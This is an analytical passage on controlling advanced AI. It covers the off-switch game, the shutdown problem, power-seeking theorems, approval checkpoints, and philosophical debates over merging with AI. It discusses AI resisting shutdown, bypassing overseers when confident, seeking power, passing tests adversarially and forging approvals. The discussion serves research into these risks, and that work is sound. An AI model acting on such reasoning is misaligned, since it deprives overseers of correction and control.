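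Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter, a second program that judges each output before it leaves the system and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. This guarantees that every output satisfies the judge, but someone still has to write a judge that recognises harm. The guarantee also holds only if the system stops. An earlier version, Melo, Máximo and colleagues' *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), points out that running a language model repeatedly in a loop, as agents do, can produce a system that never stops even though each run of the model does. A counter that shuts the agent down after a fixed number of steps would restore the guarantee. Melo and colleagues say that even this would only make it possible to check whether the system is aligned, not make it aligned.

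Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated a reply of this kind. They wrote that engineers already verify programs for uses such as train scheduling, but only highly restricted programs with restricted inputs. A superintelligence would have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input, and it would need that breadth to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. The claim that it would need such broad input is a judgement about usefulness, and no theorem supports it. Some restrictions would barely reduce a program's usefulness. A dispatching program that takes more than a day to plan tomorrow's routes is useless anyway, so limiting its running time loses nothing. Limiting what a superintelligence could observe would reduce its usefulness more.

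The paper illustrates how hard inspection can be with the busy beaver game, in which people look for the program of a given size that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping. No general procedure can identify the winners, and in 2016 about 40 programs with only five internal states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge resolved all of them, though it had to find new proofs for particular programs, as one would expect for an undecidable problem.

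*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* makes the stronger claim that theorems by Turing and Kurt Gödel imply that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. Turing's theorem alone does not show this, because a language that can express unpredictable programs can also express predictable ones, such as a program that prints the date.

### When a machine has reason to leave its off switch alone

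People might not need to predict what a machine will do if they could switch it off when it misbehaved, but a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this. Russell's example is a robot that can't fetch coffee once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) examines what would give a machine a reason to let people switch it off.

In their game, a robot can act at once without asking the human, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human to permit it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is, so it can treat her decision as evidence.

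For example, suppose a dispatching program has a plan that is worth either +10 or −20 to the company's owner, and it estimates a 60% chance of +10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. An owner who never made mistakes would permit the plan when it was good and stop it when it was bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The program therefore does best by leaving the off switch alone.

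Now suppose the program assigns a 95% probability to the plan being good. Acting at once is worth 8.5, and deferring to an owner who never makes mistakes is worth 9.5. But if the owner stops good plans and permits bad ones with the same probability *e*, deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*, which beats acting at once only if *e* is below about 9.5%.

| Program's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a faultless owner | Error rate above which deferring is no longer best |
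|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A machine has less reason to defer to its owner as its confidence rises relative to the owner's reliability. If the machine is 60% confident, an owner who does only slightly better than a coin toss would still be worth consulting, but at 99% the owner would have to be right 98 times in 100.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version. If the human is perfectly rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. For a human who makes mistakes, and a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of deferring is

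*Δ* = *σ*² · E[*π*′] − |*μ*| · Pr(*C*).

The first term is the robot's uncertainty multiplied by how strongly the human's decisions respond to what is actually good for her. The second, which is subtracted from the first, is the size of the robot's best guess multiplied by the probability that she will overrule it. If the robot is confident and the human is erratic, the result is negative, and the robot bypasses her or switches itself off instead of deferring to her.

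A machine should sometimes not defer to people. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where a big red off switch would be irresponsible. This is a problem for controlling a superintelligence, because a wide capability gap would put adults in the toddler's position. Even a machine that cared only about people's interests might then stop deferring to them. It might be right that they would be better off, but they would not be in control.

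Developers can't solve the control problem by making a machine as uncertain as possible about what humans want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants is easier to correct but less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also acknowledge that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. If the robot had another source, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

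Later work has mostly modelled the human more realistically. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects to an earlier model's portrayal of an irrational human as someone who tries to make herself worse off, and replaces her with one who reasons as well as her limits allow. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related result by Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell that when a person isn't perfectly rational, a machine that acts on her underlying preferences can serve her better than one that follows her literal orders.

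The game still assumes that the robot is trying to do what is best for the human. The theorems show that an aligned machine with the right amount of doubt has a reason to accept correction, but they do not show how to build one.

### The shutdown problem

Other theorists have looked for a way to make a machine accept being switched off, whatever its goals. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to adjust a machine's goals so that it would be indifferent to the off switch but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the most Soares's group could achieve was a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off, neither of which its owner wants.

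In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley explains why it is hard to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they must give up something they value to do so, and that more patient agents will give up more.

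Suppose, for example, that a dispatching program would deliver 100 parcels if someone switched it off tonight and 700 if it ran all week. If the program simply prefers to deliver more parcels, it will protect itself from being switched off, and would give up many deliveries to do so.

Thornley's remedy is to give the agent preferences only between futures of the same length. The program would prefer 100 parcels to 90 if it stopped tonight, and 700 to 690 if it ran all week, but it would have no preference between any future that ended tonight and any that lasted all week. A small improvement to either future, such as one extra parcel, would not change this, whereas an agent that thought the two equally good would then prefer the improved one.

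Suppose tampering with the button would make the program deliver ten fewer parcels. It would deliver 90 instead of 100 if it stops tonight, and 690 instead of 700 if it runs all week. Tampering is worse for every possible length of run, and Thornley requires his agents to reject any such option. So the program leaves the button alone, even though it is competent and may be confident in its own judgment. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it doesn't need to think that the person at the button knows best.

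The argument assumes that resistance would take some effort or resources, which it usually would. It also assumes that developers can train such unusual preferences into a capable system and confirm that they have succeeded. Even then, the agent could do a lot of damage before anyone realised they needed to press the button.

### Why Aguirre and Yampolskiy think control will fail

Aguirre offers three arguments that nobody could meaningfully control a superintelligence. The first is that control is adversarial. People would be trying to constrain something faster and better at strategy than they are, and would eventually lose whatever constraints they started with. The second is that even a perfectly aligned machine would be too fast and too complex to control. The third is that companies and countries are racing each other, which pushes them to delegate more and to neglect safeguards.

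The starting position matters in a contest between unequal players. A beginner can beat a chess master who has only a king and two pawns, and people would decide what access and resources a superintelligence started with. Aguirre would reply that a much stronger player has many chances to recover in a game that lasts for years. However, the first argument also assumes that the machine would be playing against us, which has to be argued separately.

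The second argument is the most general because it doesn't assume any conflict. However, it is more convincing about control in Aguirre's demanding sense than in the sense Chin and colleagues use.

The third argument is a prediction that people will keep racing to build more capable AI. Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary* says that companies see a chance to capture much of the world's $100 trillion annual output by replacing human labour, and that governments fear what a rival might do with the technology. But it also proposes hard limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, which governments could enforce because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. If such limits could work, the race is not inevitable. Aguirre concludes that people should not build a superintelligence, and the third argument supports that conclusion only while the race continues.

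Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* makes an earlier version of the case and puts more weight on the burden of proof. He writes that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before spending years on it, but that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that people could control a superintelligence. He borrows the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's distinction between things proved impossible from stated axioms and things called impossible merely because "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy says he is aiming to show the first kind of impossibility.

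He claims to have shown that people can make AI safer but never 100% safe. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that people can fully control something as simple as a program that plays noughts and crosses. He also argues that safety cannot be partial when extinction is possible. This standard is too strict. A machine with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe and a machine with a one-in-two chance would both fail his test, but the difference would matter to anyone deciding whether to build one.

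### Do capable agents seek power by default?

The usual reason for expecting a machine to work against people is that power is useful for almost any purpose. Whether a program's task is to deliver parcels or prove theorems, it will do better with more money and computing power, and it will do nothing if someone has switched it off. Philosophers call gaining resources and avoiding shutdown convergent instrumental goals. If the argument is right, a machine could seek power without an evolved drive to dominate, so LeCun's point about evolution would not answer the argument.

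The argument was mostly informal until a series of theorems about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) thinks those theorems assume too much about the agent's goals and surroundings, and tries to prove something more general. In his model, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. To represent complete ignorance of what the agent wants, he assumes that its goals are random, that no outcome is favored in advance, that no set of values is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

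He then proves that, between two choices, a random agent is more likely to take the one that keeps open every option the other does and adds more, because the extra options can't make things worse for the agent and might make them better. If the choice expands its options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to take it, and would accept some loss or risk to do so. Survival and free information usually count as power in this sense, and money may too.

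The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition, and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his theorems also show when an agent would give something up to gain power. He concedes that real choices rarely add options without removing others, which is a more serious limitation.

There may be no fact about which of two options gives an agent more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent eliminate any outcome it likes, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with any other should take the first option, which gives it a 100% chance of being satisfied instead of 83%. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second, which gives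 it a 50% chance instead of 33%. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will choose.

The theorems predict more for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, because being able to bring about almost anything is useful for almost every set of goals. They predict much less for an agent with rivals, because seeking power is then dangerous and rules out other things it might want. So the argument is strongest for a machine far more capable than everyone else, the case that worries Aguirre, and weakest for systems that people and other machines can still restrain.

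These theorems don't show that a machine would overthrow people, for two reasons. First, an agent can gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that each could have any topping by asking, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Such harmony seems unlikely between parties that want different things and won't give way. Second, developers try to train particular goals into a system rather than choosing goals at random. Tarsney says his work leaves open that future agents might have values that make them uninterested in power or harmless with it. His result describes what to expect if that training fails unpredictably.

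### Checkpoints and limits on knowledge

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) argues that intelligence can do little without knowledge, and that neither can do much without access to the world. Archimedes was as brilliant as almost anyone since, but he could not have discovered relativity because he lacked the mathematics and experimental results that led to it. A superintelligence that needed a new technology to overpower people would likewise have to run experiments, and some experiments, such as growing cell cultures, take time however intelligent the experimenter is.

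Luuk tests the idea by simulating an agent that searches through hypotheses, many of them useless, and gains abilities by testing productive ones. The agent's intelligence is the probability *β* that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of picking at random. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of a productive pick is *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*. When productive hypotheses are very rare, the second term is close to zero, so an agent with *β* = 0.9 can be at most nine times as fast as one with *β* = 0.1. Even an agent that always picked the best available hypothesis needed about 900 units of time in a simulated physical world, where each test was slow, compared with about nine in a digital one.

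Luuk then added checkpoints, so that ten of the hundred possible steps needed a slow authorisation. In the digital world, this reduced the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because the same delay takes up a larger share of a faster agent's time. Luuk recommends giving AI systems as few permissions as possible, requiring independent approval for critical actions, and keeping dangerous knowledge out of their training data and out of reach of their search tools.

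The simulation is useful against the view that intelligence makes everything else irrelevant, but some of what it seems to show is built into its assumptions. A more intelligent agent in this model chooses better tests but never invents a quicker test or learns more from the same one, so its advantage is capped by definition. The checkpoints always work, and they only cause delay. No agent in the simulation forges an approval or talks an official into giving one.

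Luuk discusses those possibilities separately. If approval for a critical action needs two people, a separate channel and a physical key, fooling one person isn't enough. He admits that if every complex system contains a flaw that a superintelligence could find and use, controls of this kind are ultimately futile and only alignment is left. He doubts this, because the machine would have to find the flaw, gain the access to exploit it and act before anyone responded. He also grants that purely digital attacks could be very fast, and therefore recommends adding physical steps to systems that have none. Such steps are slow and expensive, and Luuk notes that companies have an incentive to remove them, so Aguirre's third argument applies to his case for control.

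Limits on a system's knowledge face a similar problem. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence could infer a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk answers that reasoning needs confirmation, since physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but only detected it in 2012. This is a good answer for new physics, but it is much less reassuring about dangers that people already understand, because it is hard to keep published information from a system that learned from libraries and the internet.

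### Capable systems that are not agents

Another way to keep control is to build machines that answer questions or do particular jobs but don't pursue goals of their own. Aguirre calls these "Tool AI". *Keep the Future Human* argues that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that developers can make very capable systems without combining all three. For example, a program for designing medicines could be superhuman but narrow, and a dispatching program could propose excellent routes but be unable to send a truck.

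This proposal avoids much of the earlier difficulty because the arguments about off switches and power apply to agents that choose between futures, not to a system that has no preferences about the future. The system could still give bad advice, and people who always followed its advice could lose control passively.

It is also easy to turn a tool into an agent. Tarsney observes that language models are not particularly agentic on their own, but a user can supply a goal, have the model write a plan, and have other software carry it out and return the results. He expects people to do this increasingly often, because agents can replace workers instead of only helping them. Keeping powerful AI as a tool therefore requires preventing anyone with access to it from turning it into an agent, which is a task for governments and companies as much as for engineers.

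### From idealised machines to real ones

The halting problem concerns computers with unlimited time and memory, and no real computer has either. A machine with *m* bits of memory can be in only 2^*m* states. Once it returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same sequence of states forever, so an observer who waited long enough could always tell whether it would do something forbidden. Strictly speaking, then, the impossibility proof doesn't apply to any machine anyone could build.

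Pérez-Acle shows that checking finite machines is still difficult because of the time and memory it requires. A gatekeeper can find out whether a program will do something forbidden within an hour by running it in isolation for an hour. No quicker method is always right, because someone could write a program that applies the method to itself and uses the remaining time to do the opposite of what the method predicts. For a machine with *m* bits of memory, the worst case takes on the order of 2^*m* steps, and the checker needs more memory than the program it is checking, apart from a fixed allowance. So a weaker overseer can't have a perfect test for everything a stronger machine might do, even when both are finite.

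But worst cases may be rare. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which only 1.6% were unsafe. Watching each for 8 steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, and watching for 128 steps missed none. He concludes that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs. A program written to defeat a test can always behave well just long enough to pass it, but an ordinary program hardly ever does.

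How much the undecidability results matter in practice depends partly on whether an AI system is working against its overseers, which is a question about alignment and can't be settled with computability theory. A trained system is neither a random string of instructions nor a program that a mathematician designed to defeat a checker, but it would be more like the second if it could recognise tests and had a reason to pass them.

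Gatekeepers can also avoid judging every program by approving only those they can prove safe and refusing the rest. A component of some operating systems already does this with extensions that people want to add. Another method, proof-carrying code, requires whoever submits a program to supply a proof that it is safe. This could suit a wide capability gap because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the more capable party would do the harder work. Its weakness is that someone has to state exactly what the program must not do. A rule such as "never open this file" is precise enough, but "never harm anyone" is not. Pérez-Acle's forbidden action is a specified event, not a definition of harm.

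The theorems about incentives, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and by Tarsney, depend on a different idealisation, an agent that assigns a value to every outcome and always chooses the option with the highest average value. Some theorists argue that any sufficiently capable agent must come to behave this way, since otherwise others could exploit its inconsistencies, but Tarsney is sceptical. Developers train a modern neural network on examples rather than writing values into it, so they have to find out from its behaviour what it seems to be pursuing and whether it lets them correct it.

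## Philosophical arguments about whether merging preserves human agency

A full merger would leave no overseer outside the machine, but it raises problems of its own, and writers on merging often run them together. Suppose the owner of the delivery company has her dispatching program built into her brain. Four questions then arise:

- Is the merged being still the same person?
- Are its goals still hers?
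- Does the human part still make a difference to what the merged being does?
- Can she withdraw if she regrets it?

She keeps her agency only if she survives, still forms her own goals and still affects what happens, and one of these conditions can fail while others hold. If years of the program's suggestions left her caring about growth and no longer about punctuality, she would be the same person with different goals. If the program pursued her goals so well that her own thoughts never changed a decision, the goals would still be hers, but she would have no control. If machinery had replaced her brain with a perfect working copy, she might be dead even though her goals still determined every decision. Being able to withdraw protects her if any of these conditions fails.

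### Chalmers's case for integration

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers described four possibilities for people in a world with machines far more intelligent than they are. People could die out, live apart from the machines, live among them as inferiors, or integrate by becoming superintelligent themselves. He thought living apart would cut people off from progress. Living as inferiors might not work at all, he argued, because the machines would almost certainly run far faster. It would also take away much of the significance of human lives, even if the machines valued human happiness above everything else. He therefore preferred integration, which would make people the machines' peers.

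This is an argument by elimination, so it depends on how bad the other options are. Someone who would be content with Hinton's motherly machine has little reason to accept the argument. It also takes the existence of superintelligent machines for granted, and Aguirre would say that people should not build them.

Chalmers wrote that to integrate with the machines and match their speed and capacity, people would in the long run probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely". An implant that leaves the brain running would be at most a stage on the way to uploading the mind to a computer, either by replacing the brain piece by piece or by scanning it and running the result. If uploading kills people, humanity would still die out through integration, only more slowly.

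### One per cent a month

Chalmers begins with consciousness. He imagines tiny devices that learn how each neuron behaves and then replace it, one neuron at a time. The person's consciousness might vanish suddenly, fade gradually, or stay. It would be very strange if replacing a single neuron ended it. If it faded, the person might at some stage see in black and white while sincerely insisting that her colour vision was fine. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a rational person could be so wrong about her own experience, so he concludes that consciousness would most probably stay.

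Devices that behave exactly like neurons would make her insist on the same thing whatever had happened to her experience, so her insistence is not itself evidence. The argument relies on how odd the alternative would be. Some people blinded by brain damage do insist that they can see, but they bump into furniture, which she would not do.

A conscious upload might still be somebody else. Chalmers's argument that it would be the same person goes as follows:

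1. Replace 1% of Dave's brain with circuits that do exactly the same job. The result is still Dave.
2. Replace another 1% each month. No single replacement is large enough to turn Dave into someone else.
3. After 100 months no brain tissue is left, and the result is still Dave.

The reasoning resembles an old puzzle about heaps. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet taking enough grains leaves no heap. Perhaps survival also comes in degrees, and Dave dies slowly over eight years. Chalmers answers that everyone's brain matter is replaced over the years anyway, so this view would raise the question of whether ordinary life is slowly killing us too.

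He also gives an argument for the opposite conclusion. Suppose a machine scans Dave's brain without harming it and starts up a digital copy. Most people would say that the original man is still Dave and the copy is someone new. But if the copy is not Dave while the original brain is alive, it is hard to see how destroying that brain could make the copy Dave.

The two arguments conflict when gradual replacement speeds up from years to hours to seconds and becomes hard to distinguish from scanning and replacing the whole brain at once. Chalmers is unsure about instant replacement and says he would hesitate before undergoing it. He is reasonably confident that gradual replacement is a form of survival, and he would choose it over life in an increasingly slow biological body. He cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 philosophers about a machine that destroys a person and rebuilds her elsewhere from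 new matter. Of those who answered, 38% leaned towards calling this survival and 31% towards calling it death.

Even if the gradual argument succeeds, it only covers replacements in which each new part does exactly what the old part did. A perfect duplicate of Dave's brain would be no more intelligent than Dave, though it could run on faster hardware, which would help him keep pace with a superintelligence. Matching a superintelligence in anything besides speed would require changes to how he thinks, which the argument doesn't cover.

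Those changes could also come in small steps, as they do when a child grows up. People generally consider the adult the same person as the child, even though few adults want what they wanted at five. Small steps might therefore preserve the person without preserving her goals.

### Schneider's objection

The philosophers Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, imagine a shop that sells a product called Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. They argue that the customer should first find out what her essential properties are, meaning those she can't lose without ceasing to exist. If Merge removes one of them, buying it amounts to suicide, however well the resulting superintelligence does. Philosophers disagree about what these properties are, and the competing views give different advice:

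| What a person is | What Merge would do to her |
|---|---|
| Her body and brain | End her life, because machinery replaces the brain |
| A soul or other immaterial self | Preserve her only if the soul stays with the altered brain |
| Her memories, beliefs and personality | Preserve her if these carry over, unless they change too radically |
| Nothing, because the self is an illusion | Leave no question of survival, since nobody was there to survive |

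Enthusiasts for merging usually hold a version of the third view in which a person is a pattern of information, like a program that can run on different computers. Turner and Schneider object that a program is abstract, like an equation, and has no location and causes nothing, whereas people exist in space and time and act. This objection seems hasty, because an enthusiast can say that a person is a running program, which does have a location and does cause things.

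Copying is a more serious problem for the pattern view. In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*, Schneider discusses Jake Sullivan, the hero of a science-fiction novel. Jake has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to transfer his mind into an android. He lies down in the scanner expecting to wake up cured, but then a doctor tells him he can come out. The android has his memories and his legal identity, while he still has the tumour. If having Jake's pattern were enough to make someone Jake, both of them would be Jake, which can't be right.

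Schneider considers adding a requirement that a person trace a continuous path through space and time. This gives the right answer about Jake, because he walked out of the laboratory and the android began somewhere else. She adds that the requirement would rule out surviving by any kind of uploading. But it isn't obvious that it rules out replacing neurons with circuits inside the same skull, since Dave would stay on one continuous path. To argue against that procedure, she has to rely on the view that a person is their brain. Turner and Schneider argue that nobody is in a position to dismiss this view when being wrong would be fatal, though they don't claim to know that it is true.

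They therefore recommend that AI components supplement intact brain tissue and never replace it. Schneider told TNW (2019) that a few chips would be all right but that any line drawn at 15% or 75% replacement would be arbitrary. She infers that customers should stay well away from wherever the line might be. Chalmers's argument also relies on the absence of a clear line, but he infers that Dave is safe all the way to 100% replacement.

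Her advice is sensible for a customer, but it conflicts with the purpose of merging. If Chalmers is right that keeping up with machines eventually means giving up the biological brain, the safest form of merging for the person also does the least to close the gap.

A person could survive merging with a machine and still have less influence over who she becomes. Turner and Schneider discuss a theory on which people make themselves who they are partly by telling a connected story of their lives. Some devices already do part of this storytelling by photographing the wearer's day and arranging the pictures into a narrative, which makes the story of her life more like a biography than an autobiography. If identity instead depends only on memory and other psychological links, the same device could strengthen hers by preserving what she would have forgotten.

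### When a tool counts as part of the mind

People who think merging is nothing new often appeal to an argument that Chalmers made with the philosopher Andy Clark in *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). The argument starts with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about a second to turn a shape through 90 degrees in their imagination. Turning it on the screen with a button takes them about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, and they often do this to find out whether a shape will fit. If an implant turned the shape for them, everyone would call the rotation part of their thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

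They then argue that beliefs can also lie outside the head, which the philosopher Brie Gertler considers the more contentious claim. In their example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. She believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Otto's notebook does for him what memory does for her, so Clark and Chalmers say he also believed it before he opened the notebook.

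Clark and Chalmers count a tool as part of a person's mind only if the person relies on it in certain ways. Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily, and automatically trusts what he finds there. He also wrote each entry because he had accepted it as true. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this last condition was necessary, since people may pick up some beliefs without consciously accepting them.

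An AI model on the delivery owner's phone could be as constant and easy to consult as Otto's notebook, and she might come to trust it just as automatically. But if the model proposes a plan she has never considered, she can't have accepted that plan beforehand. Counting the plan as hers means dropping the requirement of earlier acceptance, and then the less she checks the model's plans, the more they count as part of her mind. That might be a fair account of where thinking takes place, but it would fail as a standard of agency, because people also lose control passively when they stop checking.

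A defender of the thesis could reply that people often have ideas they didn't plan to have, and still consider them their own. This is true, but no company trained the part of the brain that produced the idea, and no company can change it overnight with an update. Otto's notebook is also free of this kind of outside influence. If someone else had been writing in it, we would be less ready to call the entries his beliefs.

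*Generative midtended cognition* (2024) coins the term in its title for cases in which AI intervenes between a person's intention and the finished product. For example, a writer begins a sentence, the system completes it, and the writer keeps the ending because it is good enough. The paper raises concerns about authenticity, an imbalance in generative power between person and machine, and the decline of creative skill.

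Clark is relaxed about AI. His article *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) argues that it is human nature to build hybrid thinking systems that fluidly include non-biological resources. In an interview quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, he says he expects people to extend their minds routinely with personalised AI, which will count as part of the mind if it is properly integrated with what the "bio-core" knows. People have extended their minds with tools since they invented writing, but pens and calculators left the planning to their users. This long record of success is therefore weaker evidence about a machine that plans.

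In a passage quoted by *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, Clark describes the living organism as "the core and currently the most active element" of an extended mind. The paper goes on to suggest that this could change, and that people could extend a machine's thinking instead. A dispatching program might ask the owner a question whenever it needed local knowledge, as Otto consults his notebook. She would then be part of an extended mind, but in the role of the notebook, with the program in Otto's.

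### Bostrom's doubts about brain interfaces

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought brain implants an unlikely route to superintelligence. He argued that surgery carries risks such as infection, bleeding and cognitive decline, which a severely disabled patient may accept but a healthy person would accept only for a very large benefit. He also argued that most of the benefits are available without surgery, because people can already use computers with their eyes and fingers. Readers debate these reasons in the LessWrong comments on *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, where one commenter quotes him at length.

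Bostrom also argued that a faster connection would not make people think faster. The retina already sends nearly 10 million bits per second to the brain, which uses a great deal of tissue to interpret them. To use much more information, a person would need to upgrade almost the whole brain. That would amount to building a human-level AI, and anyone who could do so could just as well keep it outside the skull.

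His critics on the forum made some fair points. The passage is mostly about getting information into the brain, while Musk's complaint is about getting it out, which is far slower. One commenter thought a hybrid could outperform both people and machines for a while, so interfaces might be a useful transitional stage. But he expected the machine part to take over more and more of the thinking until the organic brain was only a tiny fraction of the mind, which would mean giving up most of what matters for human agency.

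Schneider (2019), in *Should You Merge With A.I.?*, an article written as if from the future, suggests that working memory and attention might be the bottleneck in merging with AI. These systems handle only about four chunks of information at a time, and neuroscientists suspect that they are part of the basis of consciousness. If chips can't support consciousness, surgeons could not safely replace these systems with chips. Data would then arrive through other parts of the brain faster than the part that consciously decides could process it.

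### The dilemma of approval and speed

Merging faces a central difficulty as a way to keep control. If the human part must approve every step, the pair works at human speed and loses to machines without a human part. Otherwise, the machine doesn't need the human part, and the person may have no control over what the pair does.

Many cases fall between these extremes. Suppose a project takes 10,000 steps, and the human part needs ten seconds to approve each one.

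| Machine's time per step | Steps the human part approves | Time for the project | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | None | 2.8 hours | None |
| 1 second | All | 31 hours | 11 times |
| 1 second | 1 in 100 | 3.1 hours | 1.1 times |
| 0.01 seconds | None | 100 seconds | None |
| 0.01 seconds | All | 28 hours | About 1,000 times |
| 0.01 seconds | 1 in 100 | 18 minutes | 11 times |
| 0.01 seconds | 1 in 10,000 | 110 seconds | 1.1 times |

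With the slower machine, the person can approve a hundred steps while adding only 10% to the project's time, so the dilemma isn't very severe. With the machine that is a hundred times faster, she can approve just one step in the whole project for the same 10% increase. That step might be important, such as whether to start the project at all. But something has to choose which step she sees, and only the machine has time to look through all 10,000.

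Being slow is a disadvantage for a merged human and machine only if they have faster competitors. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* predicts that competition between governments and companies will produce machines that outperform their opponents, "whether human or cyborg". Governments could in principle hold back machines that have no human part, so that merged pairs could be slow without falling behind. But if governments could do that, people would have much less need to merge to keep up.

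The dilemma is also less severe where the work is slow. In a project that waits three weeks for cell cultures to grow, as in Luuk's examples, a ten-second wait for approval makes no practical difference. The dilemma is most severe in purely digital work, such as trading, programming or attacking computer networks.

Uploading could speed up the human part, since a copy of the owner's mind that ran a thousand times faster could approve a step in a hundredth of a second. But she would then face Schneider's questions about survival, and faster thinking alone would not let her understand plans that were beyond her.

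### Acting without supervising

Defenders of merging can reply that people already do many things without consciously supervising them. As Clark and Chalmers note, processes outside consciousness retrieve memories, handle language and acquire skills. An experienced driver brakes before she has thought about it, yet braking is still her action. Agency can't require conscious approval of every step, because then nobody would have it.

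A driver's reflexive braking is her own because she learned it through years of practice, it serves a purpose she already has, and she would notice if her foot started doing something else. A device that turns her intention to move into the movement of a cursor could meet the same conditions. Unlike her reflexes, a planner far more capable than she is would have trouble meeting the third condition, because she might be unable to tell a brilliant plan from one that served somebody else's purpose.

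### Choosing only the destination

Perhaps the person needs to set only the highest goals. A taxi passenger decides where the taxi goes and can change her mind on the way, though the driver steers. If she had given a different address, she would have ended up somewhere else, so by Chin and colleagues' definition she controls her destination even if she can't drive.

A person's highest goals are much less precise than an address, though. If the owner tells her machine part to make the company flourish, it has to decide whether this means higher profits, happier drivers or fewer lorries, and by then it is making most of the choices she used to make. It might also influence her goals. Chalmers warns of an AI that fulfils people's values by changing them, and a machine that can write signals to the brain would have a ready means of doing this.

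A person does not need to merge with a machine to choose its goals, because a separate, aligned machine could take the same orders. Merging would help only if a link to her brain conveyed what she wants better than words do. The link might do this by letting the machine detect her unease about a plan before she could explain it. But it might also let the machine act on a flash of anger that she would never have put into words. In either case, somebody would still have to solve the alignment problem by making sure that the machine part pursued the goals it received.

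### Human values as an anchor

Another hope is that the human part would make the machine part behave ethically. A recent graduate who writes as Strad on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests that if AI became part of us, its motives might be tied to ours more strongly than if engineers had programmed them in. Strad calls this speculation and asks whether connecting to a superintelligence would give people full control of it.

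Chalmers compares AI that engineers design from scratch with AI that starts as an enhanced or copied human mind, and he expects the second kind to begin with roughly the values of the human it came from. This is plausible because those values would already be in the mind that the engineers copied or enhanced. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a separately trained AI that surgeons connect to a brain, because that AI might not share any of the person's goals.

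Even a copied mind might not keep its values. Chalmers notes that designers might alter them after the copying, and that in a crisis an enhanced mind might build a more powerful successor without time to get the successor's values right. He also raises the disagreement between David Hume, who thought a perfectly rational being could want anything at all, and Immanuel Kant, who thought reason itself favours some values over others. If Kant was right, reasoning might lead a merged mind to abandon the values that were meant to constrain it. The new values might be better, but the person would no longer be constraining the machine. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view but is not certain.

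Human values also carry both benefits and risks. An article for the World Economic Forum (2017) points out that greed and fear shaped human evolution, and asks readers to imagine a greedy, immoral person with the power of a robot soldier. Chalmers grants that human-based AI would inherit human faults, but says we at least understand them well. However, we understand them in people who need sleep, allies and cooperation, and it is much less clear how they would appear in someone who needed none of these.

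### The merged and the unmerged

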